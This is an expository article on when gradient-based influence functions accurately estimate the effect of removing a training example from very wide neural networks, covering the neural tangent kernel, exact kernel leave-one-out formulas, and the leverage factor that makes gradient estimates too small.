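# Influence functions in very wide neural networks: when gradient-based training-data attribution is reliable

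## What influence functions estimate, and what changes as a network gets wider

An influence function uses gradients to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to measure how much a single observation could change a fitted quantity. In machine learning, it has become a standard tool for training-data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the examples that produced it. People use influence scores to find mislabelled data, to decide what to train on, and more recently to work out who might deserve credit or payment for a model's output.

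Researchers now compute such scores for language models, with mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that carry a chosen grammatical construction or fact, and then checked whether those sentences scored highest. On average the top-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. It is hard to tell from such a result how much of the error comes from the gradient formula and how much from the shortcuts needed to compute it at that scale. A cleaner check is possible in networks with very wide layers, meaning layers with a great many units, because training becomes simple enough that the true effect of removing an example has an exact formula.

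### From a question about causes to a derivative

Training-data attribution tries to identify which training examples caused a prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought influence functions into deep learning, frames this as a counterfactual question: how would the prediction change if one example had been missing from the training set? The answer is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output or loss after retraining without that example. Measuring it directly takes one retraining per example, or 55,000 retrainings for the handwritten digits that Koh and Liang used.

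Calculus offers a shortcut. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize R. Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and call the result θ(ε). Setting ε = 0 gives back the original model, and ε = −1/n removes z altogether. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

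∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. Hence

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

This is how fast the trained parameters move as the weight changes. To estimate the effect of removal, multiply by −1/n, and then use the chain rule to carry the shift in the parameters over to the loss on a test example t:

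change in L(t) on removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The influence function is the test gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A positive value means that removing the training example z would raise the test loss, so training on z helped. The sign and scale vary between papers. Koh and Liang reported the derivative for adding weight to z, which puts a minus sign in front, and many authors drop the factor 1/n. Replacing the test gradient ∇L(t) with the gradient of the model's output gives the effect on the output. Some papers call the whole estimate IHVP, after the inverse-Hessian-vector product that takes up most of the computing time.

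H is the Hessian of the average training loss. It has one row and one column per parameter, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse adjusts the estimated effect of removing z for this curvature. If the other training examples tightly constrain the parameters in some direction, the curvature there is high and removing z moves the model very little. The same gradient moves the model much further where the curvature is low.

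The formula is a linear extrapolation, so it can be wrong even for the simplest model. Suppose we fit a single parameter to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimizing the average of half the squared distance to them. The best fit is their mean, 4. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the last number is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean actually falls to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate is a fifth too small because the mean does not depend linearly on the weight given to the 10, even though the model is linear in its parameter and the loss is quadratic.

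### The Hessian of a large network, and damping

Koh and Liang's derivation needs θ̂ to be the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one that curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse. Large neural networks violate this condition. With squared error and a single output, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first adds up, over the training examples, the outer product of the output's gradient with itself, which is a matrix of rank one. The second is proportional to the remaining training errors. A network that fits its training data exactly has no remaining errors, so only the outer products are left, and the sum of n of them has rank at most n. If such a network has a million parameters and ten thousand training examples, the loss has no curvature in at least 990,000 directions in parameter space. The Hessian then has eigenvalues of zero, so it is singular and has no inverse.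 If training stops early, some eigenvalues may be negative.

Small models can also have Hessians with zero or near-zero eigenvalues. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports both in a toy network, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) proposes avoiding the Hessian because of them.

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant γ to every diagonal entry of H and inverts H + γI, where I is the identity matrix. This raises each eigenvalue by γ, so a large enough γ makes them all positive. If γ is tiny, directions with almost no curvature can dominate the score. As γ becomes very large, curvature has less effect and the score approaches the inner product of two gradients, up to scale.

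Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, so any positive γ makes it invertible.

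Damping changes what the formula estimates, not just its numerical stability. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty to the retraining that keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. If the original training objective also penalized parameter movement, with strength λ (the ridge parameter), that penalty is already part of the loss and adds its own constant to the true Hessian. λ is therefore fixed by how the model was trained, whereas the person computing the scores chooses the damping strength γ.

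### What becomes constant as width grows

For a network with output f(x; θ), take the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters, once at input x and once at input x′. The inner product of these two gradients is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Suppose the network takes one gradient descent step of size η on example (x′, y′), with half the squared error as its loss. The parameters move by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), so the output at x changes by roughly −η(f(x′) − y′)K(x, x′). The kernel K therefore gives the rate at which correcting an error at x′ changes the output at x, which is close to what a user of attribution wants to know.

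Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the NTK and proved two things about fully connected networks. In a finite network the kernel depends on the random initial parameters and drifts during training. As the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity, the kernel at initialization converges to a fixed function, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. And in the same limit it stays at that function throughout training. For a two-layer network with ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), where only the first layer trains and all inputs have length 1, the limit has a short formula. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, work with this case:

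K(x, x′) = u(π − arccos u) / 2π, where u = x · x′

Two identical inputs get 1/2, and two inputs at right angles get 0. No data went into this function.

A wide network can learn even though its gradients barely change, as the same two-layer network shows. Its output is a sum over m hidden units, scaled by 1/√m, so changing one unit's weights by a small amount changes the output by about 1/√m times that amount. These changes add up across units, so all m units together can shift the output by something of order 1 when each moves by only about 1/√m. As m grows, each unit moves less, so hardly any ReLU switches between off and on for a given input, and the gradients stay almost the same.

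If gradients stay constant, a first-order expansion around the initial parameters θ₀ describes the network for the whole of training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in the parameters but still nonlinear in the input x. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, with squared error and a learning rate below a certain threshold, the gap between the network and this linear model shrinks as width grows, at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This bound holds throughout training.

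Lee and colleagues also tested finite networks. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images, the kernel drifted by an amount closer to one over the width, which is less than the bound allows. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer followed its linear approximation closely on all 50,000 images of the CIFAR-10 set. However, they used small learning rates, and the gap between a network and its approximation grew with the size of the training set. With cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers), the gap could become much worse late in training. They also found that a finite network's own kernel at initialization, the empirical NTK, predicted its training better than the infinite-width formula did, because a network's kernel starts out further from the infinite-width limit than it moves during training.

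### Why squared error leads to kernel regression

Once the network is linear in its parameters, squared-error training is ordinary linear regression, with the gradients ∇f(x; θ₀) as the input features. There are far more features than examples, and this is where the kernel earns its keep. Assume for simplicity that the network's initial outputs are zero, let Δ = θ − θ₀ be the movement of the parameters, and stack the n training gradients as the rows of a matrix Φ. With a penalty on movement, training minimizes

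½‖y − ΦΔ‖² + (λ/2)‖Δ‖²

where y holds the training labels. Any part of Δ at right angles to all the training gradients leaves the training predictions unchanged and only adds to the penalty, so the best Δ must be a combination of those gradients: Δ = Φᵀβ, with one coefficient in β per training example. Substitute this in, write K = ΦΦᵀ for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training examples, and the problem becomes kernel ridge regression:

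minimize over β: ½‖y − Kβ‖² + (λ/2)βᵀKβ

with the solution β = (K + λI)⁻¹y. The prediction at a new input x is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each training input. The penalty here pulls the parameters back towards their initial values, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls them towards zero. Without any penalty, gradient descent run to convergence still moves only along training gradients, so it arrives at the same formula with λ = 0, and the network fits every training label exactly.

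The Hessian drops out of the calculation. It has one row per parameter, and so infinitely many in this limit, while K has only one row per training example. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) uses this to rewrite the influence function so that the computation required depends on the size of the dataset and of the model's output. The function therefore remains computable for a network with infinitely many parameters. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) uses the same link in practice. With a Gauss-Newton Hessian, the kernel governs the influence scores, so distances derived from the kernel can be used as a proxy for influence between materials.

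Something does survive the limit, however. Give each training example its own weight in the squared error and collect the weights in a diagonal matrix W. The solution becomes

β = (WK + λI)⁻¹Wy

The weights are now inside a matrix inverse, so the prediction f(x) is a ratio of two linear expressions in a single example's weight w. This ratio is generally a curve in w, even though width made the network linear in its parameters. The influence function takes the curve's slope at w = 1 and extends it in a straight line to w = 0, as it did for the mean of five numbers.

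Everything so far applies to the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, in which parameters move so little that the linear approximation holds. In feature learning, by contrast, the network's gradients, and so its kernel, change substantially during training. Which regime a very wide network enters depends partly on how its outputs scale with width. The factor of 1/√m used above leads to a fixed kernel, while a factor of 1/m with suitably large learning rates leads to nonlinear dynamics even at infinite width. In the kernel regime, the similarity between two examples is fixed before training, so removing an example changes only how the others combine, whereas under feature learning the removed example may have helped shape those similarities. Networks used in practice generally learn features, and Lee and colleagues acknowledged that some layers of modern networks may be far from the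 linear regime.

### Two measures of success

The most direct test of an influence function is to retrain the network without each of a set of training examples in turn, then correlate the measured effects with the estimates. Researchers report Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points fit a line, or Spearman's, which measures only how well the two rankings agree. Neither depends on scale, so estimates that are all exactly ten times too small still get a perfect score. Such estimates are fine for ranking examples but useless for predicting how much the loss would change.

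The other difficulty is noise. Removing one example out of many thousands usually has a tiny effect on the model, and changing the random seed can easily have a larger one. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal-to-noise ratio of single-example effects in online reinforcement learning as extremely low.

Partly for this reason, much recent work removes many examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and record each retrained model's output on a test example. Separately, they predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models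 are enough for a stable score. Noisier settings need more retraining. *RL-IF*, for example, removes 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples in its evaluation and averages 32 retraining runs for each.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) adds up the scores of the examples in a group, which assumes that the group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues note that influence functions make the same assumption when they take a first-order expansion in the example weights. Because of this assumption, even exact leave-one-out effects need not reach an LDS of 1. A method that is badly wrong about a few unusual examples may still rank large random subsets well, since each subset mixes those few with thousands of others. A good LDS is therefore only weak evidence of a good leave-one-out correlation, and vice versa.

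### Accurate for linear models, unreliable for networks

Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression with a mild penalty on its parameters to the 55,000 digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and retrained without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted changes in the loss closely matched the actual changes. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged and whose Hessian needed a damping constant of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

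That second number was influential for a while, but it covers only the 100 training images with the largest estimates, on a network that is tiny by modern standards. Koh and Liang also started each retraining from the trained parameters (a warm start), which keeps the new model near the old one, where a local approximation is most likely to be accurate.

Later tests on other networks gave worse results. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were often wrong for deeper networks and got worse as a small network got wider. Bae and colleagues also found good agreement with retraining for logistic regression but poor agreement for neural networks. They traced most of the mismatch to differences between the retraining people run and the retraining the formula describes.

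Influence estimates did not improve with width, which was surprising given the neural tangent kernel (NTK) results. In the kernel regime, a very wide network is a linear model in its parameters. With a penalty on how far the parameters move, its training loss is strictly convex and has a single minimum, which is the setting in which influence functions are supposed to work.

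## Computing the exact effect of removing one training point from a very wide network

Zhang and Zhang computed the true effect of removing a training point without the noise of retraining. They chose a network whose infinite-width kernel has a short formula and a training objective that kernel regression solves in closed form. This gives the exact kernel effect, which is the leave-one-out effect of the kernel model, computed without treating the model as linear in an example's weight.

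### A network with one trained layer

Zhang and Zhang use the two-layer ReLU network described earlier, with inputs of length 1 and m hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ · x)

Unit r has a vector of input weights wᵣ and a single output weight aᵣ. They draw the initial input weights from a normal distribution with a small standard deviation κ, and set each aᵣ to +1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the wᵣ and minimizes

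½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σᵣ ‖wᵣ − wᵣ(0)‖²

where wᵣ(0) is where unit r started. This is the penalty on parameter movement that leads to kernel ridge regression. Choosing a small κ keeps the network's initial outputs close to zero, as the kernel formula assumes.

The kernel given earlier is the inner product of the gradients of f at x and x′, in the limit of infinite width. The gradient of f(x) with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if unit r is on for x, and zero if it is off. Since aᵣ² = 1, each unit that is on for both inputs adds x · x′/m to the inner product, so the total is x · x′ times the fraction of units that are on for both. As m goes to infinity, this fraction approaches the probability that a random direction lies within 90° of both x and x′. For two inputs an angle θ apart, that probability is (π − θ)/2π, so the kernel is cos θ · (π − θ)/2π. At 60°, for example, a third of the units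 are on for both inputs and the dot product is 1/2, so the kernel is 1/6.

### Removing a point without refitting

Write Q for the inverse matrix (K + λI)⁻¹, qᵢ for its i-th column and qᵢᵢ for its i-th diagonal entry. The kernel model has coefficients β = Qy and predicts k(x)ᵀβ. The obvious way to remove point i is to delete its row and column from K + λI and invert what is left, but with 5,000 training images that means 5,000 inversions of almost the same matrix. Zhang and Zhang instead borrow an update from online Gaussian process regression. The prediction without point i is

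k(x)ᵀ (Q − qᵢqᵢᵀ/qᵢᵢ) y

This works because removing point i has the same effect as keeping it and replacing its label with the prediction that the other points make for it. Adding c to yᵢ adds c·qᵢ to the coefficients, so setting c = −βᵢ/qᵢᵢ makes the coefficient of point i exactly zero. Point i then contributes nothing to any prediction, and the other coefficients satisfy the same equations as if it had never been in the training set. The new label, yᵢ − βᵢ/qᵢᵢ, is the value that the other points alone would predict at xᵢ.

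The formula is also cheap. Let α = Qk(x) for a given test input x. Then

change in f(x) on removing point i = −αᵢβᵢ/qᵢᵢ

One matrix inversion therefore gives the exact change in every test prediction from removing any one training point. The change in test loss is the loss at the new prediction minus the loss at the old one.

An example with two training points is small enough to check by hand. Put one input on the unit circle at 0° with label +1 and another at 60° with label −1. The test input is at −30°, and λ = 1/3. The test input is 30° from the first point and 90° from the second, so

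K = [[1/2, 1/6], [1/6, 1/2]] and k = (0.361, 0)

Adding 1/3 to the diagonal of K and inverting gives

Q = [[5/4, −1/4], [−1/4, 5/4]] and β = (3/2, −3/2)

The test prediction is 0.361 × 3/2 = 0.541.

To remove the first point, we change its label by −β₁/q₁₁ = −1.2, from 1 to −0.2, which makes the coefficients (0, −1.2). Fitting the second point alone gives the same coefficient, −1/(1/2 + 1/3) = −1.2, and predicts −0.2 at 0°, which matches the changed label. The test prediction falls from 0.541 to 0, but the gradient estimate of this fall is only about 0.23. If the correct test label is +1, half the squared error rises from 0.105 to 0.5, so the exact effect on the loss is 0.395.

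Removing the second point instead lowers the test prediction to 0.433, even though the kernel value between that point and the test input is zero. The second point lowers the prediction at 0°, so fitting the first point's label takes a coefficient of 1.5 when the second point is present and only 1.2 when it is removed. The smaller coefficient lowers the test prediction. Training points can therefore affect a prediction by changing each other's coefficients, so kernel similarity alone does not measure influence.

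The ridge parameter λ can also be interpreted as the level of observation noise. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, showed that a regularizer in the training of a wide network corresponds to observation noise in a Gaussian process whose covariance is the NTK. A larger λ corresponds to noisier labels, so the predictions depend less on any one label.

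### Why the formula applies to a wide network

So far everything is exact for the kernel model. It describes an actual network only if the network's gradients stay nearly constant during training. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why they do by looking at the second derivatives of the network's output. (This is not the Hessian in the influence function, which belongs to the training loss.)

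Their simplest case is a two-layer network like the one above, but with a one-dimensional input x and a smooth activation σ, such as tanh, in place of the ReLU. Each weight belongs to one unit, and the output is a sum over units, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries aᵣσ″(wᵣx)x²/√m. The largest curvature in any direction is therefore the size of the largest entry, which is of order 1/√m and goes to zero as the network gets wider. The gradient also has m entries of order 1/√m, but its length depends on the sum of their squares, so it stays of order 1.

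The error of the linear approximation is at most half the largest curvature times the squared distance that the parameters travel. The approximation improves with width because the curvature shrinks, while the distance stays of order 1. Each weight moves by only about 1/√m, but there are m weights. The total distance cannot vanish because, to correct an initial error, the parameters must travel at least that error divided by the greatest length of the gradient. The usual description of the kernel regime, that parameters barely move, is therefore true of each weight separately but not of the parameter vector as a whole.

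Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The scaling generally fails, at any width, in networks with a nonlinear output layer or a narrow bottleneck. Their proof needs a smooth activation, so it does not cover Zhang and Zhang's ReLU network. A ReLU is linear on either side of its kink, and the network's gradient at an input changes only when some unit switches on or off for that input.

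Zhang and Zhang therefore bound how many units can switch. The penalty pulls each unit back toward its starting point, which they show limits its movement to the order of n/(λ√m), for a fixed probability of failure. A unit can switch for input x only if its initial value wᵣ(0) · x was closer to zero than the distance the unit moved. That initial value is normally distributed with standard deviation κ, so the chance of switching is at most proportional to the movement divided by κ. As m grows, the bounds on the fraction of units that switch and on the drift of the kernel both fall like 1/√m.

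The penalty matters much more for staying near the linear approximation with cross-entropy than with squared error, where it is not essential. Without it, a classifier trained with cross-entropy on ordinary labels keeps pushing its outputs towards infinity and leaves the kernel regime. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that a penalty on distance from initialization prevents this in wide deep networks with smooth activations. They treat the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities, as part of the loss and leave the network's output layer linear. Throughout training, the gap between the network and its linear approximation is then of order 1/√width, up to logarithmic factors.

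The removal formula does not apply to cross-entropy, because the coefficients are no longer a matrix times the labels. Sun and Valaee estimate the effect instead. They removed a random half of the training data from two infinitely wide networks, one trained with cross-entropy on 10,000 digits and one with squared error on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At ten test points, the estimated changes in output and loss were close to the actual ones. This was guaranteed for the outputs of the squared-error network, because the estimate takes a single step based on the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, and with a quadratic loss that step reaches the retrained solution. The cross-entropy result is more informative because the algebra does not guarantee it.

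A strong penalty can make a network fit the kernel theory better by holding it near its starting point, but the network then learns less. Sun and Valaee also trained a finite ReLU network, with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart. Raising λ kept its parameters and predictions closer to those of its linear approximation but steadily lowered test accuracy.

### What the theorems guarantee

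Earlier work had proved that a fully trained wide network matches its kernel predictor when λ = 0. Zhang and Zhang prove it for λ > 0, for their two-layer network. Theorem 1 concerns predictions. Fix an error ε and a probability of failure δ, and suppose that 0 < λ < √n, that κ is at most of order √δ·λε/n, and that the width satisfies

m ≥ constant × n⁸ / (κ²ε²δ⁴λ⁶)

Then for any test input of length 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialization, the predictions of the trained network and the kernel model differ by at most a constant times ε. By Theorem 2, if both models' predictions are also bounded on all inputs of length 1, removing any training point changes their test losses by the same amount, up to an error of order ε.

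These widths are enormous. For n = 5,000, the size of the training sets in the experiments, the n⁸ factor alone is about 4 × 10²⁹. The full requirement is larger, because κ must shrink as n grows. Substituting the largest permitted κ turns the bound into n¹⁰/(ε⁴δ⁵λ⁸), and n¹⁰ is about 10³⁷. A larger λ lowers the bound, but the theorem caps λ at √n, or about 71, where the bound is still n⁶/(ε⁴δ⁵), which is at least 1.6 × 10²². The widest network that Zhang and Zhang trained had 80,000 units. The bound omits an unknown constant factor, but that factor would have to be smaller than 10⁻¹⁷ to close the gap.

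In the bound on each unit's movement, the expression n/(λ√m) is about 18 when n = 5,000, m = 80,000 and λ = 1. The experiments used κ = 0.01, so a typical unit starts within about 0.01 of switching. At this width, the bound therefore does not rule out every unit switching.

Another difficulty with Theorem 2 is that its ε is an absolute error, while the effect of removing one image out of 5,000 is usually tiny. An error of 0.01 in the loss would be excellent for a prediction but too large for estimating most single-image effects. If a typical effect is of order 1/n, then ε must be at least that small, and the required width grows like n¹⁴.

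On the other hand, the proof's bound for removals is probably loose. The proof bounds the gap between network and kernel separately for the full and reduced training sets, then adds the two bounds. If both networks start from the same initial weights, much of the gap is probably common to both and cancels in the difference. So the theorem establishes that the agreement holds in the limit, but it gives almost no information about how wide a network has to be, which has to be determined by experiment.

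### The width experiment

Zhang and Zhang used two classes from each of two image sets: the digits 7 and 9 from MNIST, and cars and planes from CIFAR-10. Each task had 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, scaled to length 1, with labels +1 and −1. They trained on the full training set at every step, with a learning rate of 0.001, for 5,000 epochs. They then retrained with single images left out and compared the measured changes in test loss with the exact kernel effects. The correlations were:

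| Width | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9766 | 0.9341 | 0.9683 | 0.8583 |
| 20,000 | 0.9802 | 0.9531 | 0.9808 | 0.8672 |
| 40,000 | 0.9866 | 0.9565 | 0.9904 | 0.9146 |
| 80,000 | 0.9955 | 0.9728 | 0.9960 | 0.9606 |

Every column rises with width. If the kernel's error on each effect shrinks like 1/√m, the gap between the Pearson correlation and 1 should shrink like 1/m. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell eightfold, from 0.032 to 0.004, while the width also grew eightfold. On MNIST it fell about fivefold. These are single values without error bars, so the match on CIFAR-10 could be partly luck.

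Zhang and Zhang do not say which training images these correlations cover. Their plots for width 80,000 show the 40 most influential images, and the reported values suggest that the correlations also cover 40 images. With 40 images and no ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − D/10,660, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank and is always even. This formula can produce only slightly more than half of all four-decimal values, yet all eight Spearman values in the table are among them. If the correlations covered thousands of images, the chance of this would be about 1 in 150. The amount of retraining also suggests 40 images, since the whole table would then require 320 retrainings, compared with 40,000 for all 5,000 images.

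If this is right, the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most influential images are the ones whose effects stand out most clearly from any finite-width error. The table doesn't show whether the kernel also ranks the other 4,960 images correctly. The selection can also inflate the correlations in another way. Suppose half of the 40 images were helpful and half harmful. A method that got every sign right but ordered the images within each half at random would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. Compared with that baseline, 0.86 at width 10,000 is modest, but 0.96 and 0.97 at width 80,000 are still good.

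Zhang and Zhang also do not report the λ used for the table. When they repeated the comparison on multi-class versions of both datasets, again for the 40 most influential images at width 80,000, they used λ = 4 for MNIST and λ = 10 for CIFAR-10. These penalties are fairly strong, which makes it easier for a network to stay near its kernel. Good agreement at λ = 4 would not imply good agreement with almost no penalty, which is closer to how people usually train.

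The table compares retrained networks with the exact kernel effect. It supports using the kernel effect in place of retraining, at least for the most influential images in shallow networks that are wide enough. It does not test influence functions, because the kernel effect involves no derivative with respect to an example's weight. To test them, one can compare the gradient estimate with the kernel effect for thousands of images without retraining any networks.

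### Other uses of the closed form

The removal formula is also useful outside attribution. *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues, 2022) applies it to people's requests to have their data deleted. People whom a model has turned down may be given advice, such as how much more a loan applicant would need to earn. This advice may stop working once someone else's data is removed from the training set and the model changes. The paper searches for the most damaging deletions and finds that removing just two training points could invalidate up to 95% of the advice. This is a worst case over the choice of points, but it shows that single-point effects are not always negligible.

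If the test point is the removed point itself, the formula becomes even simpler. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, use it in this form:

error at xᵢ without point i = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ)

Here hᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹, is the leverage of point i. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the point's own label determines the model's prediction on it. In the two-point example, the first point has a training error of 1/2 and a leverage of 7/12, so its leave-one-out error is (1/2)/(5/12) = 1.2, as before. When λ = 0 and the network fits every label, the training error and 1 − hᵢ are both zero. But their ratio equals βᵢ/qᵢᵢ for every positive λ, and this has a finite limit as λ goes to zero if K is invertible.

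Averaging the squared leave-one-out errors over the training set estimates test error without a test set. Bachmann and colleagues checked this estimate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the kernel of an infinitely wide five-layer network. It followed the actual test error closely for training sets of about 500 to 20,000 images. It also followed the test error closely as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, provided they scored the left-out predictions against the original labels.

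They also studied networks in which only the last layer trains and the other layers keep their random initial weights. With 5,000 training images and almost no penalty, both the test error and the leave-one-out error spike when the width is close to 5,000, where the network has just enough features to fit every label. Near that width, some training points have a leverage very close to 1, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ gives a huge number. The training errors are zero there, so the spike comes entirely from how much the model changes when it loses an example. At larger widths, the error falls again. The effect of removing a point therefore doesn't change monotonically with width, and width relative to the number of examples matters as much as width itself.

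Most of these results compare a kernel model with itself, so they do not show that a finite network behaves like its kernel. The exception is a test in which Bachmann and colleagues took ordinary image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the top layer of each on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For ResNet18, the leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and the test accuracy was 67.2%. For DenseNet161, the worst match among the four pretrained networks, they were 71.3% and 72.5%. When only the top layer is trained, a network is exactly linear in its trained parameters, so with squared error the removal formula holds at any width. These accuracies are averages, which can be accurate even when many of their terms are uninformative, so the close match is weak evidence about rankings of individual images. But anyone who fine-tunes only the last layer in this way can compute exact leave-one-out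 effects with a single matrix inversion.

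## How regularization sets the error of the gradient formula

The influence function also has a closed form at infinite width, so we can compare it with the exact kernel effect for every training point without retraining. For changes in a test prediction, the influence function gives the right sign but is always too small in magnitude, by a factor that depends on the training point and the ridge parameter λ but not on the test point.

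### The same formula with a different residual

In the kernel regime, the gradient of the loss at training point i is the residual f(xᵢ) − yᵢ times the output gradient φᵢ, the i-th row of Φ. The Hessian of the training objective is ΦᵀΦ + λI. This objective sums over the examples instead of averaging, so the factor 1/n drops out, and the influence function gives

estimated change in f(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φᵢ · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

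where φ(x) is the output gradient at the test input. To swap the matrix in the middle for the kernel matrix, note that (ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ = Φᵀ(K + λI), and so (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ = Φᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹. Everything in front of the residual then becomes the i-th entry of Qk(x), which is the αᵢ of the removal formula:

estimated change in f(x) = αᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The exact change is −αᵢβᵢ/qᵢᵢ, and yᵢ − βᵢ/qᵢᵢ is the value that the other points alone predict at xᵢ. Writing f₋ᵢ for the model trained without point i, we get

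exact change in f(x) = αᵢ (f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Zhang and Zhang prove the corresponding results for the test loss as their Propositions 1 and 2.

The two formulas differ only in the residual. The test prediction f(x) is the sum of αⱼyⱼ over the training points, so raising label i by one changes the prediction by αᵢ. Removing point i is equivalent to changing its label to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), the prediction of a model trained without that point. The influence function in effect changes the label only to f(xᵢ), the prediction of a model that has trained on the label and partly fits it.

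In the leave-one-out error formula that Bachmann and colleagues use, the ordinary residual is 1 − hᵢ times the residual without the point, where hᵢ is the leverage. The factor arises because the ordinary residual is −λβᵢ and the other is −βᵢ/qᵢᵢ. Their ratio, λqᵢᵢ, is the i-th diagonal entry of I − K(K + λI)⁻¹. Hence

estimated change = (1 − hᵢ) × exact change

The mean of five numbers is a special case in which each number has a leverage of 1/5, so the estimate there was a fifth too small.

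Statisticians have known this relation for ordinary linear regression since the 1970s, but *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that machine learning work on influence functions often overlooks it. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses it to get every leave-one-out fit from a single regression, if no leverage equals 1. A point with a leverage of 1 is the only one that constrains the model in some direction, so removing it would make the fit no longer unique, which a positive λ prevents.

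The relation also gives a rough check without computing the kernel. For squared error, 1 − hᵢ is the training error on a point divided by the error the model would make on it without training on that point. If a network's typical error is 0.01 on its training data and 0.2 on new data, its influence scores are probably only about a twentieth as large as the true effects.

### Small errors where the network learns little

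In the two-point example with λ = 1/3, the ordinary residual at the first point is −1/2 and α₁ is 0.451. The gradient estimate for removing that point is therefore −0.226, when the true change in the test prediction is −0.541. Repeating the calculation for a weaker and a stronger penalty gives:

| λ | Prediction at the removed point (label 1) | Exact change | Gradient estimate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
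| 0.01 | 0.97 | −1.051 | −0.023 | 2% |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | −0.541 | −0.226 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.03 | −0.035 | −0.033 | 95% |

The estimate is nearly right at λ = 10, where the model has learned almost nothing and predicts 0.03 for a label of 1. At λ = 0.01, the model fits its data well, but the estimate misses 98% of the effect. As λ grows, the estimates rise and then fall, while the true effect shrinks steadily. Comparing raw influence scores between models trained with different values of λ can therefore be misleading.

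For the test loss there is another source of error. If Δ is the exact change in the prediction f(x), and y is now the test label, the exact change in half the squared error is

(f(x) − y)Δ + ½Δ²

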